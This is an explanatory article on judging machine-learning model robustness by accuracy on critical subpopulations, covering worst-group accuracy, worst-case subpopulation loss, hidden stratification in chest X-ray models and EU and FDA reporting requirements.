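# Measuring model robustness by performance on critical subpopulations

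## Average accuracy, subpopulations and robustness

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from the usual ones. Under one of several more precise definitions, a model is robust if it performs acceptably on every subpopulation that matters. A subpopulation is the set of all possible inputs that share a stated property, such as texts with negation, very long texts or photographs of streets at night. This approach corrects the common practice of summarizing a model's performance in one number.

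Average accuracy is the share of examples in a test set that a model gets right. A test set is a collection of examples that the developers kept out of training and for which they know the right answers. If the inputs in use resemble the test set, average accuracy is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right, but it doesn't show which kinds of inputs the model gets wrong. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give an extreme example in which a system has an average accuracy of 90% because it is right on all 90 test examples from one group of people and wrong on all 10 from another.

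### The average as a weighted sum

A slice is the set of test examples that stands in for one subpopulation. The subpopulation "reviews with negation" includes every such review that anyone might write, while the slice contains only the few hundred that someone's rule found in the test set. A rule that looks for "not" and "never" will miss reviews whose only negation is "hardly". *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) includes this gap in its notation. It treats an example's true membership in a slice as an unobserved variable, and the output of the engineer's slicing function, a small program that returns 1 or 0 for each input, as a noisy guess at that variable.

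Suppose that a test set of $n$ examples falls into $K$ slices that do not overlap and that together cover the whole set. If slice $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and the model's accuracy on it is $a_k$, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, a_k .$$

Both conditions are needed. A slice of long reviews and a slice of reviews with negation would overlap, and the sum would count the shared reviews twice.

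Each slice therefore affects average accuracy only in proportion to its share of the test set. If a slice makes up 1% of the test set, getting every example in it wrong costs a model only one percentage point.

Suppose a company has 2,000 customer reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and 400 of them contain negation. The company is choosing between two models, A and B.

| | Without negation (1,600) | With negation (400) | All reviews (2,000) |
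|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,520 right (95%) | 300 right (75%) | 1,820 right (91%) |
| Model B | 1,472 right (92%) | 340 right (85%) | 1,812 right (90.6%) |

The formula gives A an average of 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91 and B an average of 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 85 = 90.6, a difference of eight reviews out of 2,000. B leads by ten points on the negation slice, but that slice has a weight of only 0.2, so the lead adds 2 points to B's average. A's three-point lead on the other reviews has a weight of 0.8 and adds 2.4 points to A's average. Anyone who goes by the average would therefore pick A, which is probably the wrong choice for a company that mainly wants to catch complaints like "does not work, never again".

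*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from six countries. Microsoft's program was 93.7% accurate overall. Its accuracy was 100% on lighter-skinned men, 98.3% on lighter-skinned women, 94.0% on darker-skinned men and 79.2% on darker-skinned women. The overall figure is the average of these four, weighted by each group's share of the photographs. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for about 70% of the errors. Grouping the photographs by sex or skin type alone would have hidden much of this weakness, since the program scored 89.3% on all women and 87.1% on all darker-skinned people.

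### How a model comes to fail on one kind of input

Part of the explanation is that training also uses an average. The standard procedure adjusts a model until its mean error over the training examples is small, and a rare kind of example contributes little to that mean. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data made up of points in a plane that belong to two classes. A straight line separates over 95% of the points, but the true boundary departs from that line in two small regions. An ordinary neural network learned the line and missed the departures. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.56 overall but 52.94 and 68.75 in the two regions.

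Another cause is a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, which crowd workers wrote, sentences with the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" were very often contradictions. A model can do well on such data by answering "contradiction" whenever one of those words appears, but it will then mislabel sentences that contain one and aren't contradictions.

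*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) compared models' average accuracy with their accuracy on the worst subpopulation. It divided MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of negation. The smallest group, sentences that follow and contain negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A standard language model of the time reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. The second figure is the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a fixed list of subpopulations. For models A and B above, with the two slices as the list, it is 75% and 85%. The paper also tested an image model on birds pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. That model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

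These models date from 2019, and their scores don't indicate how well a current model would do. The more lasting lesson is that measuring accuracy on the training data would not have revealed the weakness, because the same models were at least 99.9% accurate there even on the worst group.

Other names for this problem include "shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans", which both appear in the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its questioner for cues.

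Some subpopulations may just contain more hard cases, so a low slice score does not prove either cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the general point that comparisons between groups can mislead, because differences in the make-up of the groups' data directly explain some of the differences in performance.

### When the mix of inputs changes

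A weakness on 20% of inputs is a bigger problem if the 20% may become 50%. A distribution shift is any difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts of the sort that arise in real applications, describe such changes with a mixture. Each kind of input $d$, which they call a domain, has its own distribution $P_d$, and the data as a whole have the distribution

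$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d ,$$

where the weights $q_d$ add up to 1. In a subpopulation shift the weights change and each $P_d$ stays as it was. There are more reviews with negation, say, but they are the same sort of reviews with negation as before. If the new data come from domains that had no weight at all in training, such as a hospital that supplied none of the training images, Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization.

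They admit that the border is blurred, since a domain can be present in training at a very low frequency. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, draw it elsewhere and count attributes missing from the training data as one of four basic types of subpopulation shift, alongside spurious correlations, attribute imbalance and label imbalance. The narrower sense, in which familiar kinds of input appear in new proportions, fits the weighted sum because the slice accuracies stay the same and only the weights change.

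The mix of groups in a test set can change average accuracy a lot. In IJB-A, a face benchmark from the US government, darker-skinned women make up only 4.4% of the people. If the four groups of parliamentarians had been in IJB-A's proportions, with the same accuracy on each group, Microsoft's program would have scored about 97.8% instead of 93.7%.

### Robustness as a floor

A subpopulation of any size is critical if failure on it would matter enough to warrant judging the model's score on it separately. Under the definition considered here, a model is robust if it performs acceptably on every critical subpopulation.

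We still have to specify the list of subpopulations and the minimum acceptable accuracy. If the list contains reviews with and without negation and the minimum is 80%, model B is robust and model A is not. If the minimum is 90%, neither is robust. The list also has to be fixed in advance because, as Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero if one group contains only its mistakes.

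Accuracy on subpopulations is a measure of robustness because it limits how far average accuracy can fall when the mix of subpopulations changes. The average is a weighted sum of the slice accuracies, so if none of them is below 80%, no choice of weights can bring the average below 80%. Sagawa and colleagues state the same fact in terms of loss, the numerical penalty for errors. The worst expected loss over all mixtures of the groups equals the expected loss on the worst single group. Model B's average therefore cannot drop below 85% however many reviews with negation arrive, whereas A's can fall to 75%. This guarantee assumes that the slices cover all incoming data, that the measured accuracies are close to the true ones, and that the inputs within each subpopulation do not change.

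Many researchers use "robustness" to mean something other than performance on subpopulations. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, calls the notion "ill-defined". Often it means stability, where the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, for example when a synonym replaces a word. In security work it means resistance to changes that an adversary chooses in order to cause a mistake. It can also mean good performance on data from another setting, such as a different hospital or a later year. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking of any such claim "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The subpopulation definition concerns robustness of accuracy, or whichever score suits the task, to a change in which kinds of input appear. The ambiguity has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust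 but, as Tamponi and colleagues complain, provides no metric or threshold for robustness.

Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. A program that labels every review "positive" is perfectly stable, and no attacker can change its answer, but it misclassifies every negative review. For a real example, Koh and colleagues cite work on image models that cope with corrupted images but do badly on images from a different dataset.

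### Where the definition came from

Measuring robustness on subpopulations comes partly from the practice of reporting results by group, which Barocas and colleagues call disaggregated evaluation. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender. In face recognition, according to Barocas and colleagues, researchers have broken results down since the early 2000s, by pose and lighting as well as by race, gender and age. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which cites the FDA requirement as a precedent, proposes that every released model come with a short document, the model card, that gives its results for separate groups of people, for conditions relevant to the application and for combinations of these. Including conditions such as lighting extends the method beyond fairness between people.

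Measuring robustness has a slightly different aim from reporting on fairness. A fairness report measures gaps between groups, but a gap can close because accuracy falls on the group where the model does better. If model A's accuracy dropped to 75% on reviews without negation, its gap would disappear without benefiting anyone. Robustness is measured by the minimum accuracy across subpopulations, which would not improve in this case.

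The word "critical" comes from Chen and colleagues, who define slices as "application-critical data subsets" that a practitioner specifies in code. Their examples include cyclists for a self-driving car and questions for a dialogue system. They warn that models with high overall performance may have unacceptable failure rates on such slices, which is nearly the opposite of robustness as defined here. However, they give this warning as a reason for their main subject, a way of training models to do better on the slices. Jain and colleagues use "group robustness" for a closely related problem, minimizing the loss on the worst group.

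*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani et al., 2021), a toolkit for testing language models, treats subpopulations as one of four kinds of robustness test, alongside transformed inputs, attacks and separately collected evaluation sets. It should therefore not be credited with defining robustness as performance on critical subpopulations.

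## Choosing how to score robustness across subpopulations

Dividing a test set into slices gives each model several scores, so choosing between two models requires a rule for comparing them. The main options are a minimum score for each named slice, the largest gap between a slice and the average, the accuracy on the worst group, and the average loss on the worst subpopulation of at least a given size. The last needs a longer explanation, so the table covers only the first three, for models A and B and for a poor model that gets 70% of reviews right whether or not they contain negation.

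| | Model A | Model B | Poor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% on both slices | No | Yes | No |
| Largest gap below the average | 16 points | 5.6 points | 0 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 75% | 85% | 70% |

### A minimum for each named slice

The minimum score can differ between slices. A company might accept 80% on reviews in general but demand 95% on reviews that report an injury. When a model fails, the developers also know which slice fell below its minimum.

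However, a pass-or-fail score doesn't rank two models that both pass, and the minimum may be out of reach. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that differences in the data collected for each group of patients limit the best score any model could get on that group. Similarly, if careful readers can't agree on the label of one sarcastic review in five, no model will reach a 90% minimum on sarcasm.

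The other weakness is that the list of subpopulations can be incomplete. *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the subpopulations a model serves worst are often unlabeled or unknown in practice. Evaluators can't set a minimum for a subpopulation they haven't thought of.

### The largest gap from the average

A gap accounts for the difficulty of the task as a whole and does not require deciding what performance is acceptable, so it is useful for finding slices on which a model behaves unusually. But it is a bad way to choose a model. The poor model in the table has a gap of zero, the best possible, even though it does worse than A and B on both slices.

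Something similar happens in practice when developers train a model to have equal scores across groups. According to Pfohl and colleagues, this often improves the model for no group and can make it fit every group less well, including those it already performed poorly on.

There is also a problem with using the average as the point of comparison, because the average includes the slice. If a slice has weight $w$ and accuracy $a$, and the model's accuracy on everything else is $b$, then

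$$\text{gap} = (1-w)(b-a).$$

Model A is 20 points less accurate on reviews with negation than on the others. Negation appears in 20% of reviews, so accuracy on this slice is 16 points below the average. If negation appeared in half of them, the gap would shrink to 10 points, even though average accuracy would fall from 91% to 85%. Comparing the slice with the rest of the data, instead of with the average, gives a gap of 20 points in both cases.

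### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy ranks models by their accuracy on the group where they do worst, which is the lowest the average can fall when the mix of groups changes. Some papers call this "subgroup robustness". *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) uses the similar term "multigroup robustness" for a different property, which belongs to training methods: corrupted training data about one group should not affect predictions for another.

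Scoring a model only by its minimum accuracy across slices ignores how it performs on the rest. A model with 75% accuracy on one slice and 99% on nine others ties with a model that has 75% on all ten. The minimum also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the data. Splitting a slice in two can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a team that examines its model more closely will tend to report a worse score. Chance errors on many small slices lower the observed minimum further. It therefore makes little sense to compare minimum accuracies from two different lists of slices.

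The choice of metric can also change which group scores worst. Pfohl and colleagues studied models that predict in-hospital deaths from the records of 212,140 patients. The loss in each group largely followed the group's death rate, partly because of how they measured loss. They used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which is easy to keep low by predicting survival when nearly everyone survives. A model that gave every patient the death rate in their age group as their probability of dying would have a loss of about 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90, of whom 4.1% died, and about 0.04 for those aged 18 to 30, of whom 0.7% died.

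Using AUC instead of loss can change which groups appear to fare worst. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The standard model's AUC was 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest patients, though with a wide margin of error for the young, and 0.89 for those aged 30 to 45. Looking only for the highest loss would probably have missed the young patients. In one adjustment, Pfohl and colleagues subtracted from each group's loss the part that its death rate alone would produce.

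Picking models by their worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not clearly improve the worst-group AUC, so selecting for the worst group does not necessarily help that group.

### Worst-case subpopulation loss

All of these rules need a list of groups. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) propose one that does not. They show how a list can fail with the example of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. When they examined the squared error of the model that predicted doses best, large differences between groups appeared when they grouped patients by age and race together instead of separately. An evaluator with one slice for each age band and one for each race would have missed these differences.

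The evaluator chooses a set of attributes $Z$ and a minimum proportion $\alpha$ instead of listing groups. Subpopulations may differ on the attributes in $Z$, such as a patient's age and race or a review's length and product category. These attributes can be continuous, so the evaluator doesn't have to set a cutoff for a "long" review. A subpopulation counts only if it makes up at least a proportion $\alpha$ of the population.

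Write $\ell$ for the model's loss on an input. The conditional risk $\mu(z)$ is the average loss over all inputs whose attributes equal $z$:

$$\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Z = z].$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is simply the error rate among, say, reviews of 300 words. Now let $P_Z$ be the distribution of the attributes in the whole population. The subpopulations that count are those that could make up a share $a$ of at least $\alpha$, with some remainder $Q'_Z$ making up the rest:

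$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{\,Q_Z : P_Z = a\,Q_Z + (1-a)\,Q'_Z \ \text{ for some } a \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

The worst-case subpopulation loss is the highest average loss over all of them:

$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q_Z \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q_Z}[\mu(Z)].$$

The supremum, "sup", is the lowest number that is at least as large as the average loss of every subpopulation in the set. For $\alpha = 1$, the set contains only the whole population, so $W_1$ is the ordinary average loss.

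### Why it is an average over the worst part of the data

The set $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ usually contains infinitely many subpopulations, but finding the worst one doesn't require searching it. Someone who wants the worst subpopulation with at least 40% of all reviews can sort the reviews by conditional risk and take them from the highest down, stopping at exactly 40%. Taking more would add reviews with lower or equal risk, which could not raise the average, and neither could swapping a review already taken for one left out. So $W_\alpha$ is the mean conditional risk of the worst $\alpha$-fraction of the population. Portfolio managers use the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes.

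Take a third model and sort the 2,000 reviews by length into five bins of 400, treating each bin as one value of $Z$.

| Length | Shortest | Short | Medium | Long | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The average error is 12%. The worst 20% of the data is the bin of longest reviews, so $W_{0.2}$ is 30%. The worst 40% is the two bins of longest reviews, so $W_{0.4}$ is the mean of 30% and 12%, or 21%.

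When $\alpha$ falls inside a bin, the worst subpopulation takes only part of that bin. A formula that Li and colleagues take from the literature on financial risk covers every case:

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\ 0)\big] \right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a cutoff, and the minimum occurs when a share $\alpha$ of the data lies above it. For $\alpha = 0.4$, a cutoff of 12% works. Only the longest reviews, a fifth of the data, exceed it, by 18 points, so the expected excess is 3.6 points. Dividing by 0.4 gives 9 points, and adding the cutoff gives 21% again.

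When negation is the only attribute, whether model A or model B looks better depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, A has the lower error, 9% compared with 9.4% for B. At $\alpha = 0.5$, B has the lower worst-case error, 10.8% compared with 13% for A. Their worst-case errors are equal at an $\alpha$ of about 0.87, so B is the better choice for anyone concerned with subpopulations smaller than that.

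### The certificate $\alpha^*$

An evaluator may find it easier to say what error is acceptable than to choose a size. Li and colleagues then reverse the calculation and find the smallest proportion at which the worst case is still acceptable:

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\,\},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the highest acceptable loss. They call this a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better. In the example with five bins, suppose that 20% error is acceptable. The worst 40% has 21%, slightly too much, so $\alpha$ has to grow into the medium bin, where the error rate is 8%. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the worst-case error is

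$$W_\alpha = \frac{0.2 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 12 + (\alpha - 0.4) \times 8}{\alpha} = 8 + \frac{5.2}{\alpha},$$

which equals 20 when $\alpha = 5.2/12$, or about 0.43. Every subpopulation by length that contains at least 43% of reviews therefore has an error rate of 20% or less.

That is a weak assurance for anyone who writes long reviews, because the certificate doesn't limit the error in smaller subpopulations. Models with different weak spots can also have the same $\alpha^*$. For example, if the two longest bins had error rates of 8% and 34% instead of 12% and 30%, $\alpha^*$ would still be 0.43. Li and colleagues present most of their results as plots of $W_\alpha$ against $\alpha$, which show such differences.

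### Estimating it from a test set

Each bin's error rate was easy to estimate because each bin held 400 reviews. With several attributes, or a continuous one, there may be only one example for each value of $Z$. The evaluator can then see whether the model got that example wrong, but not how often it fails on similar examples. Sorting examples by their individual losses doesn't help, because if a model gets 12% of examples wrong, its worst 12% are all errors, whatever kind of errors they are.

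Li and colleagues therefore estimate $W_\alpha$ in two stages. They split the evaluation data and use one part to fit an auxiliary model that predicts the loss from $Z$. Their image experiments used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They then apply the auxiliary model to the other part and average the predictions over the worst $\alpha$-fraction. Their earlier conference version used this average as the final estimate, so any error in the predictions carried over into it.

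The later version adds a correction. Among the examples in the predicted worst fraction, it averages the difference between actual and predicted loss and adds this to the estimate. If the auxiliary model predicts a 25% error rate for its worst fifth of reviews and the model under test in fact gets 28% of them wrong, the correction adds 3 points. In formal terms the added quantity is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big),$$

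where $n$ is the number of examples in the second part, $\hat\mu$ is the auxiliary model, and $\hat\tau$ is $1/\alpha$ for examples in the predicted worst fraction and 0 for the rest. The two parts of the data then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the two results. The same procedure works with more than two parts.

Under some technical conditions, the evaluator can compute a confidence interval, and the error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even when the auxiliary model improves at the slower rate $n^{-1/3}$. In a simulation where the true value was 0.647, the uncorrected estimate also approached that value as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000, so the correction probably matters most when data are scarce.

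The correction can't fully make up for a bad auxiliary model. If that model picks out the wrong reviews, the corrected figure is roughly the true loss on those reviews, which tends to be lower than the loss on the worst ones. Small subpopulations also need much more data, because the paper's bounds on the error grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proposes a similar worst case in which the user chooses which parts of the distribution may change, for example clinical practice but not the patients. Li and colleagues argue that its estimator is not properly corrected for bias, because it estimates the cutoff $\eta$ separately instead of minimizing over it. The practical difference may be small, since changing $\eta$ slightly near its best value hardly affects the formula.

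### The warfarin and satellite tests

For warfarin, Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression, XGBoost and random forests on data from 4,788 patients. They let $Z$ include everything known about a patient. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models, even on the worst 5%, which they consider a reason to prefer the simpler model. But all four models did badly on that 5%, with a loss up to six times the average. Some of this loss may come from variation between patients that no model could predict from the available data, and the worst-case loss does not distinguish this variation from a correctable fault.

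Li and colleagues checked the measure against later data using satellite images. They calculated four models' worst-case losses on images from before 2013, then looked at how the models did on images from 2016 to 2018. The models had to assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. One model was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The others were first trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labeled photographs.

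| Model | Accuracy, earlier | Loss, earlier | Accuracy, later | Loss, later | Accuracy in Africa, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

DenseNet IRM looked best by average loss on the earlier images but had the lowest accuracy on the later ones. The CLIP model looked best by worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ shrank, and it did best on the later images both overall and in Africa. In two other comparisons, the model with the lower worst-case loss was also more accurate later. A weaker CLIP model and ResNet-18 had the same average loss, 2.84, but the CLIP model had a loss of 3.47 on the worst 10% and a later accuracy of 45%, compared with 5.05 and 40% for ResNet-18. Another CLIP model had a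 loss of 3.54 on the worst 10% and a later accuracy of 48%, compared with 6.07 and 45% for VGG-11.

This is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues deliberately made average loss fail to identify the CLIP model. The model's average loss was originally 1.6, by far the lowest of the four. They rescaled its confidence until its loss was as high as the worst of the others, to test whether their measure would still identify it. The rescaling may also have helped the model on the worst-case measure. Rescaling doesn't change which category a model ranks first, but if it made the predictions less confident, as the narrow range of losses suggests, it brought the losses on easy and hard images closer together. The later accuracies don't have this problem, and they show a real but moderate lead for the CLIP model of 3 to 5 points overall and 5 to 7 in Africa.

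All three comparisons also set a CLIP model against models trained in an older way, and CLIP already had a reputation for robustness, so they don't establish that the measure could rank models of the same type. CLIP is also not robust to every choice of groups. Across nine benchmarks, *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré) found gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy for CLIP and similar models used without further training.

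Li and colleagues acknowledge two technical weaknesses. In the satellite test, the auxiliary model underestimated the most extreme losses, but it did so more for CLIP's rivals, which if anything favored them. They also measured loss in that test by cross-entropy and left a thorough study of right-or-wrong error for later, noting that its all-or-nothing values make the conditional risk harder to estimate. An evaluator who wants results in error rates, as in the example with five bins, therefore has less evidence to rely on.

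### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The worst subpopulation may not correspond to any real group. With enough attributes, it could consist of long reviews of kettles, short reviews of shoes and anything written on a Sunday, which share only a high error rate. Such a group would be hard to name, and its share of the inputs might never rise on its own. Li and colleagues concede that their measure can be too conservative when some combinations of attributes belong together more naturally than others.

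They reply that the evaluator controls how pessimistic $W_\alpha$ is. Anyone who cares about groups the size of known minorities can set $\alpha$ to match those sizes. In the warfarin data, the least represented race among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5%, so they set $\alpha$ to 5%. The choice of $Z$ matters at least as much. In the satellite test, the worst case was milder when $Z$ contained only region and year than when it contained all the information about each image. It was much more severe for every model once $Z$ included the correct category. An evaluator who doesn't want to settle on one $\alpha$ can average $W_\alpha$ over several values, or combine it with the ordinary average.

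This answers the charge of pessimism fairly well, but it gives up part of the original advantage. The evaluator no longer has to name the groups or think of their combinations, but still has to name the attributes, and the measure can completely miss a failure along an attribute that isn't in $Z$. Suppose reviews with negation are equally common at every length, and model A's errors depend only on negation. With length as the only attribute, A's conditional risk is 9% everywhere, so the worst-case error is 9% for every $\alpha$. A would therefore count as robust for subpopulations of any size, although it misclassifies a quarter of reviews with negation.

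There is strong reason to keep minimum scores on named slices, because they are easier to explain to a customer or regulator and a failure is easier to act on. Worst-case subpopulation loss is more useful as an additional check over a broad set of attributes than as a replacement. If it is much higher than the loss on any named slice, the list is probably missing a combination of attributes, and examining the examples with the highest predicted loss can help identify it.

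## Deciding which subpopulations are critical

Evaluators who set minimum scores for subpopulations have to choose which ones to include, because a dataset can be divided in far more ways than anyone could check. A subpopulation can be critical because failing on it would cause serious harm, because it appears often in use, because similar models are known to fail on it, or because the law requires reporting results for it. Harm should usually count most, because even a large weakness may not matter to anyone.

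### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that detects 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

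The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Cases with a drain made up 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set, so the overall AUC mostly reflected them. The positive predictive value, the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

A patient with a drain is already being treated, and a treated pneumothorax is usually benign, whereas an untreated one can kill. The model was therefore worst at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Its overall AUC closely matched the published result for this kind of model and did not reveal this problem.

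Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabeled subsets and the model may do badly on some of them. They found an even larger gap in a collection of X-rays of bones and joints, where the AUC for detecting abnormalities was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The gap was partly due to the labels, since only 60% of the X-rays with this disease were labeled "abnormal". But they considered the gap unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. The size of a gap is therefore not enough to decide whether a subpopulation is critical.

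### Harm, frequency and known weaknesses

Multiplying the number of inputs by the error rate and the harm per error gives a rough way to compare a rare subpopulation with a common one. Suppose the company with the customer reviews receives 1,000 complaints about late delivery and 10 reports of an injury each month. If the model misreads 10% of the complaints and 30% of the injury reports, it makes 100 errors on the complaints and three on the injury reports. But if misreading an injury report does 100 times as much harm as misreading a complaint, those three errors do three times as much harm as the 100. The harm estimates will be guesses, but even a bad guess is better than treating all errors as equal.

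The relevant frequency of a subpopulation is its frequency in use, which can be very different from its frequency in the test set. If a model screened patients as they arrived at an emergency department, few of them would probably have chest drains, even though 80% of the pneumothorax cases in its test set had one.

A known weakness is a reason to test a subpopulation, but it doesn't by itself make the subpopulation critical. Goel and colleagues recommend starting with published research on the task, such as the finding that negation is difficult for models of natural language inference. If there is none, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' results suggest looking at cases that are rare, poorly labeled, hard to tell apart or missing a convenient clue like the drain. A model for detecting hip fractures, for example, had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle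 ones.

People can draw up the list in two main ways. In the first, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, experts write down the relevant subpopulations in advance and label the test set accordingly. This lets a profession agree on standard definitions, but it misses whatever the experts don't think of, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete. In the second, error auditing, someone reads through the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. Auditing takes less labor and is how the radiologist discovered the problem with drains, but an auditor can easily overlook a rare subpopulation. Automatic search can help with this, although people still have to judge whether what it finds is important.

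### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report some results by group. The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" (European Commission, *Article 13*, current text). The technical documentation must also include the degrees of accuracy for such groups (European Commission, *Annex IV*, original text).

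Neither passage lists the groups or sets a minimum score for them. Both concern only groups of people, so they don't cover slices such as long texts or texts with negation. However, Article 13 requires providers to disclose foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, and these could well include blurred scans or long documents on which the model is weak.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone category covers fields including employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus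 on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A program that sorts customer reviews would probably fall into neither category.

Measuring accuracy by ethnicity requires data about ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. One condition, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* page, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

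In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the FDA increasingly expects developers to validate performance across representative populations. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its lower-priority "B-list", and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

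Even a final version would not be binding. In separate guidance on AI devices, quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FDA says that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Still, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval, so developers have a practical reason to report results by group.

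### Kinds of attribute and where the labels come from

To turn a subpopulation into a slice, the evaluator needs to know which test examples have the relevant attribute. This is easy for some attributes and very difficult for others.

| Kind of attribute | Examples | Usual source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Length, negation, word overlap | A rule in code |
| Content | Topic, rarity of names | Keyword lists, classifiers, programs that tag names |
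| People | Age, skin type, dialect | Records, human labelers, the people themselves |
| Origin | Hospital, scanner, date | Metadata stored with each example |
| Demands of the task | Skill, number of steps | Benchmark authors, worked solutions, language models |

Rules based on surface form are easy to apply and, for properties like length, exact. Word overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, only makes sense for tasks with at least two inputs, such as natural language inference. A list of keywords may be enough to identify topics. To find rare names, a program tags the names and the evaluator then looks up how often each one appears in a large collection of text.

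A keyword search can miss members of a subpopulation even when nearly everyone it finds belongs there. In *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, researchers identified three groups of patients by searching radiology reports for keywords. Clinicians checked 150 studies for each set of keywords and found high precision, meaning that nearly all the patients placed in each group belonged there. But the researchers acknowledge that the search may have missed other patients in those groups. To estimate how many, someone would also have to check a sample of the patients that the keywords did not pick out.

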